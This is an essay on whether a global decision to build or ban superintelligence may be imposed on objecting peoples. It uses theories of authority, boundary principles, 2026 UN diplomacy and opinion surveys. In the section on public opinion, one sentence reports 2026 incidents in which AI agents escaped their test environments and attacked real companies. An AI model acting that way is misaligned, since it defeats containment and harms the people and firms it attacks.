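# Whether a global decision on superintelligence may be imposed on peoples who object

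## The two decisions and what makes imposing them a question of legitimacy

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but several companies are working towards one. If somebody builds it, everyone on Earth will live with the result, including peoples who objected. If governments ban it everywhere, peoples who wanted it will go without any benefits it would have brought them.

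Superintelligence could bring very large benefits and very large harms. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) assume that it will arrive, without arguing that this is likely this century, and ask what would follow. The benefits they list are machines that could do almost all human work, including research; economic growth that is faster by perhaps several orders of magnitude; and medicine that might stop ageing from limiting the human lifespan. They also think it plausible that the risk of destruction, up to human extinction, would not be very small.

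A *decision to build* is a choice, by one or more states, that lets someone create superintelligence even though some peoples object. A government that declines to stop a company inside its borders from creating it has also made this decision, so the decision can happen without a vote or an announcement. A *decision to prohibit* is a choice that bars the creation of superintelligence everywhere, including for peoples who want it. It may be permanent or last only until some condition is met. The British House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026, as Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

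With most technologies, peoples can go separate ways. France runs nuclear reactors and Germany has shut its own. Superintelligence leaves much less room for this. A people that dislikes it could refuse the products or ban them at home, but would still be exposed to extinction, or to a weapon designed abroad with the machine's help. A prohibition with exceptions fails for the same reason. If the danger comes from the system existing anywhere, one exempt state is enough to produce it. Exemptions would also spread, because a state that watched a rival build under one would have strong reason to demand its own. Bostrom and colleagues describe such a race, in which developers who want to be first cut their safety research and refuse delays.

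All of this assumes that the danger is global. If superintelligence were about as dangerous as a new chemical plant, each people could decide for itself, and most of the difficulty would go away.

### Four questions about one decision

People who argue about such decisions tend to conflate four questions: whether the decision is correct (leads to the better outcome), whether it is lawful, whether people accept it, and whether those who made it had the right to make it for everyone else. Legitimacy here means only the last of these, the right to make a decision that binds others.

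Social scientists often use "legitimacy" to mean acceptance. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe that it is, so a good survey could establish its legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates this descriptive sense from the normative one, in which a regime may have no right to rule even if everyone believes it does. Theorists disagree about how far legitimacy is independent of correctness. Philip Pettit, a republican political theorist, holds that a state can impose a perfectly just order and still be illegitimate because of how it imposed it. John Rawls allowed that unjust institutions can be legitimate, but not that just ones can be illegitimate.

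Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, borrow a case from a novel, Neal Stephenson's *Termination Shock*, that pulls the four questions apart. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Suppose, as Fung and Gray do, that the United States is well governed and that its people back him because they expect to gain. Suppose also that no law forbids the scheme and that worldwide it does more good than harm. It is then correct, lawful and popular at home. Some countries still get worse storms, and nobody in them had any say. Perhaps he had a right to go ahead regardless, but nothing in the first three answers shows it. (In the novel one country sends soldiers.)

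### States, peoples and two principles

A people is a political community with a claim to govern itself. It may differ from the state that speaks for it, though news reports would treat a quarrel over superintelligence as one between states. The Montevideo Convention, which Goodin quotes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, requires a state to have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to deal with other states. The Kurds are a people with no state of their own, and a dictatorship can sign a treaty in the name of a people it has never consulted.

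Self-determination is a people's claim to decide its own political status and development. Both sides can appeal to it. A people that fears superintelligence will say that others are risking its future, and a people that wants superintelligence will say that others are blocking the future it chose. It is far from obvious what the claim covers when two peoples' choices are incompatible.

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century British philosopher, held that power may be used against someone's will only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote about individuals, so applying this harm principle to whole peoples extends it. The principle seems to support prohibiting superintelligence, since anyone who builds it endangers others, but this depends largely on whether the principle covers a risk of harm as well as actual harm.

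### Where a right to bind could come from

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz takes the basic problem to be how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Philosophers have offered three main kinds of answer, which have very different implications for a people that refuses to accept a decision.

The first is consent. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people begin with no duty to obey anyone else and can acquire one only by agreeing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) names A. John Simmons and Leslie Green as modern defenders of this view. On this account, a people that refuses a prohibition has no duty to obey it, however wise it is.

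Defenders of ordinary states often argue that people who never explicitly agreed to a country's laws accept them tacitly by staying. David Hume objected that this is like telling a man whom others carried aboard a ship that he accepts the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. Even if the argument works for countries, it fails for a decision that covers the planet, because people who object have nowhere to move.

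Consent theory does not by itself condemn building superintelligence. Rost reports an argument that developing it without the explicit consent of humanity is an impermissible imposition. But Simmons and Green defend people's right not to have others place them under duties, and a builder abroad places foreigners under no duties. The argument therefore needs the further premise that exposing people to a grave risk requires their consent, just as commanding them does. That premise is plausible, but without some account of which risks count, it would also forbid flying aeroplanes over other people's houses.

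With the premise added, both decisions are illegitimate on the consent account whenever even one people objects to each. In most disputes a consent theorist can recommend leaving people alone. Here that advice works only if everyone able to build superintelligence happens not to. If one of them does build it, the objectors must either bear the risk or stop the builder by force, and nobody has consented to either. The more general complaint is that the account lets a few people block something urgent for any reason or none. David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, proposes a repair he calls normative consent, under which some refusals are void because those who refuse ought to have agreed. Simmons's objection to theories of hypothetical consent seems to apply here too. Such theories may show that an arrangement is good, but not that anyone has agreed to it.

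The second answer rests on fair procedure among equals. People who must live under a common rule but disagree about what it should be can each have an equal part in making it. Thomas Christiano, as Rost summarises him, asks that institutions treat persons as equals in ways that those persons can recognise. The result then binds a people that took part on equal terms and lost, much as an election binds voters whose candidate lost, but not a people that had no part. A vote alone is not enough. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, excludes procedures in which an entrenched majority outvotes an entrenched minority without offering reasons. A small people that expects to lose every global vote on technology could fairly raise this objection.

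Applying the procedural account to the whole world raises the question of who counts as an equal. If each person has an equal vote, India outvotes all the Pacific island states together by about a hundred to one. If each state has an equal vote, a citizen of Tuvalu has vastly more influence than a citizen of India, and governments that never consult their peoples vote alongside those that do. No existing assembly easily fits the standard.

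Raz's own answer, the service conception, bases authority on good results for the people it binds. An authority has a claim on someone if that person would probably act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. For example, a group of fishermen may all have reason to preserve a stock but overfish when each sets his own limit. A quota helps them preserve it, and Raz treats this ability to secure coordination as a major source of political authority. Refusal alone does not remove an authority's claim, so a fisherman who rejects the quota is still bound by it if it serves him in this sense.

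A government might prefer that nobody build superintelligence but believe it must race because its rivals will. A common ban would let it act on reasons it already has, so on Raz's account the ban could bind it even if it refused to sign. A people with high death rates from diseases that superintelligence might cure could consider the danger and still think the gamble worth taking. If only its own prospects counted, the ban might not serve it. But its reasons presumably include a duty not to endanger others, so whether the ban binds it depends on how large the danger is, which is itself in dispute.

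Raz's account therefore yields authority only over some people and on some matters. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff uses the term "authority gaps" for cases where a law does not morally bind everyone it claims to bind, and considers whether the law's democratic origin might close some of these gaps. If so, the second and third accounts could work together. Raz also made an exception for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. He had personal choices in mind, such as a man's choice of friends, which should remain his own even if government psychologists would choose better. A people could make a similar claim about its whole way of life, though the analogy weakens once its choice puts other peoples' lives at risk.

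Two objections apply to imposing a decision because it is the right one. Estlund calls the inference from knowing better to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". Simmons imagines a state that annexes its neighbour's territory by force and then governs it justly, and he expects most people to feel that something is still missing. He is arguing against functionalism, a view related to Raz's. Functionalism holds that some ends are so urgent that they justify rule without the subjects' consent, whether or not the rule serves each subject's own reasons. Functionalists reply that the injustice and violence of real annexations influence our reaction to the imagined one.

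Functionalism probably gives a global prohibition its most direct defence. Preventing extinction is about as urgent as any goal, and the defence need not claim that the ban is good for every people under it. But it must show that the ban is necessary, and the annexation case is a reason for caution, because governments have often judged their own rule necessary for other people's welfare. The political theorist Anna Stilz seeks a middle position, in which institutions should reflect the judgments and priorities of the people under them, but dissenters who reject the demands of basic justice lose this protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this position is stable. If refusals count only where the functionalist case is already weak, Stilz's view and functionalism lead to nearly the same results in practice.

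Raz's account is also hard to apply to decisions of this kind. Rost reads him as limiting the service conception to cases where subjects can still judge how the authority performs. Fishermen can do this by counting fish. With a first decision on superintelligence, there is no earlier performance to judge, and if the decision to build goes badly enough, there may be nobody left to assess it.

### Who should have a say

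A fair procedure needs a list of participants, which no procedure can draw up for itself. A vote on who may vote needs voters, who must themselves be chosen by someone, and so on. Political theorists call this the boundary problem and have proposed two competing principles for solving it.

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray trace the idea to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion, but he worried about its implications. He recalled a Latin American friend who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because so much of their future depended on the results.

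Goodin accepts the consequence that Dahl found troubling. He argues that territorial electorates once made sense because people who lived near each other had the most frequent, deep, wide-ranging and certain dealings with each other. Distance mattered only as a stand-in for those dealings, and a state's actions now reach far beyond its borders. Goodin would therefore add a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which everyone outside a state who is affected by its actions has a vote, and would leave local matters to be decided locally.

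The usual complaint about the all-affected principle is that it includes far too many people. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, finds Goodin's expansive reading the only coherent one and concludes that the principle therefore cannot set sensible boundaries, which was its original purpose. This objection has some force against letting foreigners vote on a country's schools, but much less when a decision might kill everyone, because everyone is then the right group to include. The critique adds that a right to take part need not be equal if it rests on interests. A shared risk of death makes people's stakes more alike than usual, but the hoped-for benefits differ a good deal between, for example, the old and the young.

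Uncertainty about who is right is another argument for giving many people a say. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that it is highly risky to give a tiny minority special influence over the fate of the species, because we are uncertain about morality and should find out what risks people would actually choose to take. They mainly criticise a school of thought in existential risk research whose members come from a narrow, well-funded circle. Their argument applies equally to a handful of companies that decide to build superintelligence and a handful of experts who decide that nobody may.

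The narrower *all-subjected principle* holds that those who are ruled should have a say in how they are ruled. Abizadeh develops it from the value of personal autonomy. He argues that coercion always subjects one person to another's will, even when it leaves plenty of good options open, so a democratic state owes a justification to everyone it coerces. Those people must actually participate in the process of justification; it is not enough that they would have agreed if asked. The argument depends on coercion, not on merely being affected. Since border guards coerce foreigners as well as citizens, Abizadeh concludes that a state may not settle its border regime alone.

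Under either principle a say is less than a veto. A people may have its full share of influence and still lose.

The two decisions differ in this respect, because a decision to build affects everyone but gives orders to few people. The builder's own citizens pay taxes for the project and obey its secrecy rules, while a farmer in Senegal receives no orders from anyone. Under the all-affected principle he should have a say, but under the all-subjected principle he has at best a very weak claim to one. Goodin points out that most states claim the power to punish foreigners abroad who threaten their security, so the builder's criminal law might apply to the farmer if he planned to sabotage the laboratory. That would entitle him to a say in the law on sabotage, but not in whether the laboratory should exist. The farmer could also complain of domination, which in Pettit's theory means living under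 another's power to interfere at will, whether or not anyone uses it. That complaint depends on what the builder could later do with the machine.

A decision to prohibit superintelligence both affects and binds everyone. Each state would have to forbid its companies from developing it and punish those that continued, and the rule would apply even to peoples who had never considered building it. Both principles therefore require that all peoples have a say.

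If the all-subjected principle alone determined who must participate, a prohibition would need the participation of the entire world and a decision to build would need hardly any of it. A state could then endanger foreigners without answering to them, as long as it gave them no orders, which is hard to believe. Abizadeh relies on the all-subjected principle because it is enough for his argument about borders, and he says he does not reject the wider all-affected principle. But the all-subjected principle is not enough for a decision to build. Anyone who rejects the all-affected principle needs another reason why the builder must answer to the farmer, and the harm principle is the obvious candidate.

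## Establishing who objects and whose objection counts

Nobody has put either decision to a vote of the world's peoples. The evidence about which peoples object comes from speeches, joint declarations and opinion surveys, most of which concern AI in general, so it supports only a rough answer. The United States government would object to a global prohibition, and Russia and China would probably object to one that other states had written. Governments that worry about the technology have mostly asked for testing and oversight, not a ban. Ordinary people seem warier than their governments in some rich countries, especially the United States, and more hopeful in many poorer ones.

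### What governments said in late 2026

In September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the United Nations General Assembly, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

The United States objected most bluntly to global rules. On 22 September, President Trump told the Assembly that he would not stifle the technology's growth. The next day Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Kratsios supported international dialogue but opposed any global regulator.

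Kratsios also said that the American people's representatives would legislate for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own peoples. If only a people's own representatives may bind it, a world regulator has no right to bind Americans, however sensible its rules. But this argument only limits who may make rules for a people. It does not help the farmer in Senegal, whom American legislators do not represent and whom an American laboratory might endanger. Kratsios's government could reply that the danger is imaginary, and Trump did mock warnings that AI could "kill us all". The dispute would then be about the size of the risk, which a claim to represent Americans cannot settle.

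It is also unclear what Kratsios was rejecting. Trump had asked Americans in his speech to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and Kratsios did so. His rejection therefore covers global control of any AI, including the chatbots people already use. A ban on superintelligence in the narrower sense would require some global control, so the American government would presumably oppose that too. But Kratsios's speech is weaker evidence that it would oppose a narrow agreement than the wording suggests. In the same week, as the Center on International Cooperation notes, the United States reached a limited deal with China on AI incidents.

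The heads of the American laboratories took a different position from their government. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the same meeting that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.

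China's ambassador, Fu Cong, responded by calling for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). His position is far from the American one, but he did not request a ban. China Daily (2024) reported an earlier speech in which Fu opposed letting a few countries impose their rules on others, and defended the right of developing countries to use new technologies on an equal footing. If Beijing still holds that view, it could object to a prohibition drafted in Washington or Brussels even if it shared the aim.

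Russia's deputy ambassador wanted humans to keep control of AI but said that each state should decide its own controls. Xinhua reporters 尚 and 谭 (2026) add in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that he insisted on dialogue between governments, conducted by consensus. A consensus rule gives every participating state a veto, so it applies the consent account of authority to diplomacy, but with states rather than peoples giving consent.

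A group of mostly smaller powers wanted more. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to test frontier models, the most advanced ones, before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

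The leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission backed this text at its launch. Several reports put the number of countries at 22, but the published list has 22 leaders, including two from Finland and the head of the Commission. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that 32 states and the Commission had backed it by 20 November. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch. Italy and Poland were also missing. The first list had no Latin American or South Asian leaders and only two from sub-Saharan Africa.

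The signatories did not call for blocking or slowing research, as the Romanian outlet DCNews points out. A second declaration, the Paris Call of 9 November, goes further in accepting development. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with a shared interest in building advanced AI that is safe and widely available. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the Paris Call's signatories promised common evaluations, including for loss of control, and better reporting of serious incidents. Developers committed to having ways to shut their systems down, and governments committed to clarifying who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

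On 23 November, Barbados and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown that gave a hearing to the states with the least power over the outcome. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said there that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, as EconoTimes reported in *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). This position is close to the all-affected principle. Guterres also asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

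Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no chance to give their view on rules that affect them. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) records that she also wanted a "kill switch" to let her government cut off its access to a company's models in an emergency. Participants asked for more access as well as more safety. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), they proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up shared regional pools of the processors that run AI, and Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

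None of this has much force yet. The Berliner Zeitung found no donors named for the three-billion-dollar fund that Guterres wants, and no sign that Washington or Beijing had committed to anything. But the summit does show that some poorer and smaller states fear both harm from systems built elsewhere and missing out on AI's benefits. Either decision on superintelligence could therefore give them grounds to object.

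On this record, several governments object to global control, but none of the three declarations contains an objection to building superintelligence as such. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, did set a condition when he told the Council that developers must not increase AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand, assess and control the risks. Guterres said much the same in Bridgetown. Taken literally, this condition rules out building superintelligence until someone knows how to control it. Whether France counts as an objector therefore depends on whether anyone does, and French experts might disagree with an American company's experts about that.

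### What publics say

The best-known demand for a prohibition came from outside government. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

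The second condition requires public agreement in addition to a safe design, but it doesn't specify which public has to agree. If a majority of the world's population is enough, India and China alone account for more than a third of it. If each people must agree, one refusal keeps the prohibition in place for everybody. If the public of the building country is enough, the condition gives people in other countries no say.

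The signatories also require buy-in only for lifting the prohibition, not for starting it. They can defend this by arguing that waiting keeps both options open, while a bad outcome from building superintelligence might be permanent. A people that expected superintelligence to cure its sick would answer that the loss is also permanent for those who die during the wait. In any case, the asymmetry needs to be justified, because one part of humanity would also be imposing the prohibition on another.

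The institute published the statement with a poll of 2,000 American adults, taken in late September and early October 2025. Sixty-four per cent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Five per cent favoured fast development without regulation. Few polls come as close to the question at issue, because respondents judged whether anyone should make superhuman systems.

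The 64 per cent combines two groups who disagree. Some would never allow superintelligence, and others would allow it once it was proven safe, so convincing proof would satisfy only the second group. The phrase "proven safe" also invites agreement, as it would in a question about a new drug, and the institute that published the poll wants a prohibition. Even allowing generously for all this, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that Americans as a people have chosen to race. But it does not show whether they would impose a ban on other countries, or accept one imposed by other countries.

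The best evidence for comparing countries concerns AI in general. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a survey of more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, conducted in early 2025. Respondents said whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34 per cent were mainly concerned, 16 per cent were mainly excited and 42 per cent were equally both. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans.

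Concern does not consistently rise or fall with national wealth in these figures. South Korea is rich but relatively unworried, while Brazil is poorer and about as worried as the United States. Awareness tracks wealth much more closely. Around half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. Pew collected these figures before the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked real companies, so concern may have grown since.

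A larger study found a clearer divide between rich and poor countries. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In emerging economies, 57 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, against 39 per cent in advanced economies. Some of the gap may arise because the survey was conducted online, and people who are online in poorer countries tend to be younger, richer and more urban than their neighbours. I would not expect this to explain the whole gap, since governments of poorer countries express a similar attitude when they ask for computing power.

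If the pattern carries over to superintelligence, popular opposition to a prohibition would come more from poorer countries, and opposition to building would come more from richer ones, including the United States, the country most likely to build. That would complicate the view that a reckless American public is gambling with everyone else's lives. But the pattern may well not carry over, because people can trust a translation program and still want nobody to build a machine that outperforms humans at everything.

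Pew also asked whom people trust to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own country, 53 per cent the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. The United States and China have the greatest power to make either decision, but most people in most of these countries do not trust them to make the rules.

### How a count of dissent goes wrong

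If someone used this material to map who objects to building superintelligence and who objects to prohibiting it, much of the map would be wrong.

Governments do not always speak for their peoples. Bahrain's foreign minister signed the Finnish call, but he serves a king who appoints the government. His signature is hardly evidence of what Bahrainis want, though it is good evidence of what the Bahraini state wants. The same goes for statements by China's ambassador, who represents leaders that citizens cannot vote out.

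An election narrows the gap between a government's position and its people's, but doesn't close it. Americans elected Trump, so Kratsios had a better claim to speak for them than an official of an unelected government would. But they chose a president on prices, immigration and many other issues, and the poll suggests that most of them want tighter limits on superhuman AI than Kratsios does. The poll doesn't override the government, because representatives may properly decide against the polls. Still, an objection from the American government establishes only the state's position, not whether the American people object.

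A state can also consent on behalf of peoples inside it who do not. The Sámi, an indigenous people, live in the north of Norway, Finland, Sweden and Russia. Norway and Finland launched the call for control, but neither country's elected Sámi parliament is among the signatories. Surveys don't fill the gap, because a representative sample of 1,000 Norwegians would include only about ten Sámi, too few to measure Sámi opinion. This hardly matters if objections are weighed by the number of people who hold them. But on the consent account, a people's refusal counts because it is a people, so the usual ways of measuring opinion miss the objectors who matter most.

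Treating silence as objection is another source of error. Thirty-two states had signed the Finnish call by late November, so about 160 members of the United Nations had not. Some of these, including the United States, reject global control. France did not sign at the launch, but its foreign minister asked the Security Council for common international rules two days later. Britain did not sign either, although its foreign secretary told the Council that governments could not leave public safety to technology companies, and its House of Lords had debated a moratorium on superintelligence earlier in the year. A state may not have signed because it disputes the wording or wants to run a rival initiative.

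Many states may be silent simply because they have no specialists to tell them that there is a decision to object to. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. Gill cited World Bank figures according to which low-income countries have six teams for responding to computer security incidents, while high-income countries have 500. Treating these states' silence as agreement is open to Hume's objection to tacit consent, that silence means little from someone who had no real chance to refuse. It would be equally wrong to record every silent state as a dissenter.

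Using an AI product does not amount to consenting to superintelligence. Defenders of the AI companies sometimes point to the hundreds of millions of people who use their products, and argue that people would not keep paying for a technology they did not want. But a student who uses a chatbot to correct her essay has agreed only to the correction, and she may use it only because her classmates do. Consent also requires a way to withdraw. With the kill switch Mottley wants, a buyer could say "No more" and the service would stop. A people could withdraw from an ordinary product in that way, but not from the effects of a superintelligence in another country.

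The last error is to treat an answer about AI as an answer about superintelligence, which can exaggerate either objection or support. The Future of Life Institute responded to the September speeches and declarations with a statement, published by Aguirre (2026) as *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Yet the Finnish call does not mention superintelligence, and Aguirre went on to demand measures that its signatories had not requested, including a halt to AI systems that improve themselves. Conversely, someone could cite Kenyan or Indian optimism about AI as support for superintelligence. Trump's change of vocabulary makes such confusion more likely. If "superintelligence" comes to mean any clever program, polls about it will become less informative.

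Low awareness raises the harder question of whether an uninformed objection should count. Medicine suggests a partial answer. A patient's agreement to an operation means little if nobody explained the operation to her, but her refusal stands even if she understands it poorly. The surgeon may try to inform her but may not operate if she still refuses. By analogy, surveys of people who have barely heard of AI cannot establish that a people has consented to run the risk of superintelligence or to give up its benefits, though they might establish that the people refuses one or the other.

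The analogy is imperfect because the patient's refusal does not affect other people. When one people refuses the risk of superintelligence and another refuses a ban, one refusal must be overridden. Still, ignorance seems to weaken a claim that people consented more than a claim that they objected, and this applies equally to those who would build superintelligence and those who would prohibit it.

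No government or pollster has yet produced enough evidence to establish soundly that a people objects. Whoever asks them would have to define superintelligence clearly, explain the main hopes and dangers, and describe the actual choice, including what happens if other peoples choose differently. The answer should come through a vote or through a body that the people recognises, such as an elected legislature or an indigenous assembly. Where a dictatorship makes this impossible, a careful survey may be the best substitute, though people who fear their government may not answer candidly. Until such evidence exists, it is fairest to treat dissent from both decisions as likely and its distribution as mostly unknown.

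### Whether people accept being outvoted

Even a perfect count would show only who disagrees with a decision. People who dislike a result often accept it because they accept how it was reached. A defender of either global decision might therefore hope that dissenting peoples would accept the result of a fair worldwide vote.

Some evidence supports the first step, that people are willing to give a world body power. *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera, 2022) reports a survey experiment in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. It used a conjoint design, in which respondents compared invented versions of the UN. Nine features, concerning the UN's authority over states and who would control its decisions, varied independently and at random, so the researchers could estimate how much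 each one added to or took from a version's appeal.

Respondents widely favoured keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members. They also favoured giving control to bodies that would represent citizens more directly than governments do. But their preferences depended partly on whether a reform would increase or reduce their own country's influence. A rule's fairness may therefore not be enough to win over people who expect to lose influence, and they are the people whose acceptance matters.

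For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), Ghassim and Markus Pauli gave randomly chosen groups in 17 countries different descriptions of a world government and compared the support for each. People were more favourable when the description made the government democratic, or limited it to global issues, than when it left the design open. The United States stood out for its opposition. A prohibition on superintelligence would need roughly the kind of authority people favoured, limited to one global danger. The experiment suggests that such an authority would be less unpopular than diplomats tend to assume, except in the United States, whose cooperation it would need most.

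The researchers did not tell participants in either experiment that they had lost. People can easily endorse binding majority decisions in general while imagining themselves in the majority, and an American who likes a stronger UN may change his mind when it closes his employer's laboratory. Research on "losers' consent" addresses this more directly. In *Losers' Consent*, Christopher Anderson and colleagues (2005) compared winners and losers of elections across many democracies and found that the losers were generally less satisfied with how democracy worked. The gap varied with the institutions and widened with repeated defeat.

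In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Persson, Mikael Gilljam and colleagues report a series of experiments, some using invented scenarios and others real decisions. Each experiment separated the effect of how a decision was made from the effect of whether participants got what they wanted. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept the result, but getting their preferred outcome had a far stronger influence. The decisions mostly concerned small domestic matters. It would be surprising if procedure counted for more when survival or a cure for one's child was at stake and foreigners cast most of the votes.

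Losing an election is also bearable because there will be another one. A people outvoted on a temporary prohibition could campaign to end it, much like an ordinary opposition party. A people that opposed building superintelligence and was outvoted might have no later vote in which to reverse the result, and the same is true of a people outvoted on a permanent prohibition that could not be repealed. So the findings on elections, though already discouraging, probably overstate how readily people would accept an irreversible global decision.

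How much a people's objection matters depends on what gives anyone the right to bind them. Acceptance alone does not confer that right, since a people might accept a decision out of habit or fear, or because their newspapers reported nothing about it. They might also reject a decision that others were entitled to make, as a polluter may reject a fair ruling against him.

Acceptance still matters to each account of authority, but in a different way. Consent theorists require actual agreement by the people concerned, and a Spaniard who tells a survey that she favours a stronger UN has not agreed to anything on Spain's behalf. For those who rely on fair procedure, support for a voting rule before anyone knows the result is useful evidence that people think the rule treats them as equals. Anger afterwards is weaker evidence that it did not. On Raz's account, an authority must be able to coordinate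 people in order to serve them, so a prohibition that most peoples ignored would lose both its effect and its claim to obedience. A government that cites a survey in support of either decision should therefore say whether it is offering the survey as evidence of consent, of fair procedure or of the ability to coordinate people.

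## Estimating what each decision imposes on those who object

How much an objection should weigh depends partly on what the decision would take from the people who object. Economists use the term "externality" for a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the choice that caused it. In the textbook case, a factory pollutes a river, and its owner keeps the profit while the villages downstream lose their fish. Because the owner doesn't pay for the lost fish, he pollutes more than he would if they were his.

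Building superintelligence would have both positive and negative externalities. About 96 per cent of people live outside the United States, so they would be most of the dead if an American company built a machine that killed everyone, and most of the patients if it built one that cured cancer. Unlike the factory owner, the builder would die with his neighbours, which gives him some reason to be careful. That may not be enough, because a selfish builder ignores everyone born after him. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

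A prohibition also has externalities. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that protecting the villages imposes a cost on the factory, so a court that decides between them is choosing who will bear a cost. If governments banned superintelligence because their own citizens feared it, patients abroad would lose possible cures, whether or not that counts as harming them.

### Who can bring each outcome about

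Building superintelligence takes far fewer actors than prohibiting it. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett 2007) sorts global public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed, by who has to supply them. Deflecting an asteroid is a "single best effort", because one capable state could do it for the whole planet. Eradicating polio is a "weakest link" problem, which requires success in every country because the virus can spread again from the last one that harbours it. Barrett puts agreements on what states ought not to do in a separate category, "mutual restraint".

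Building superintelligence is like deflecting an asteroid in that a single actor could do it and everyone would be affected, but people disagree about whether the result would be good. A prohibition requires every actor capable of building superintelligence to refrain, so it fails if any one of them does not.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how, when several actors can each do something alone, the most optimistic one decides for all. Suppose ten laboratories could each build superintelligence, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its system is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. Real laboratories share evidence and staff, so their errors would overlap and the chance would be lower. A prohibition that needs ten states to agree would also have about a 65 per cent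 chance of failing if each state had an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. Without some way to override single actors, the peoples who fear superintelligence are therefore more likely to have a decision imposed on them than the peoples who want it.

### How likely a catastrophe is

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of about 16 per cent. Others estimated the chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI and that this would cause the same outcome, with a median of 10 per cent and a mean of about 19 per cent. Losing control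 is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second event cannot be more likely than the first, even though respondents gave it higher estimates.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) debated existential risks. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

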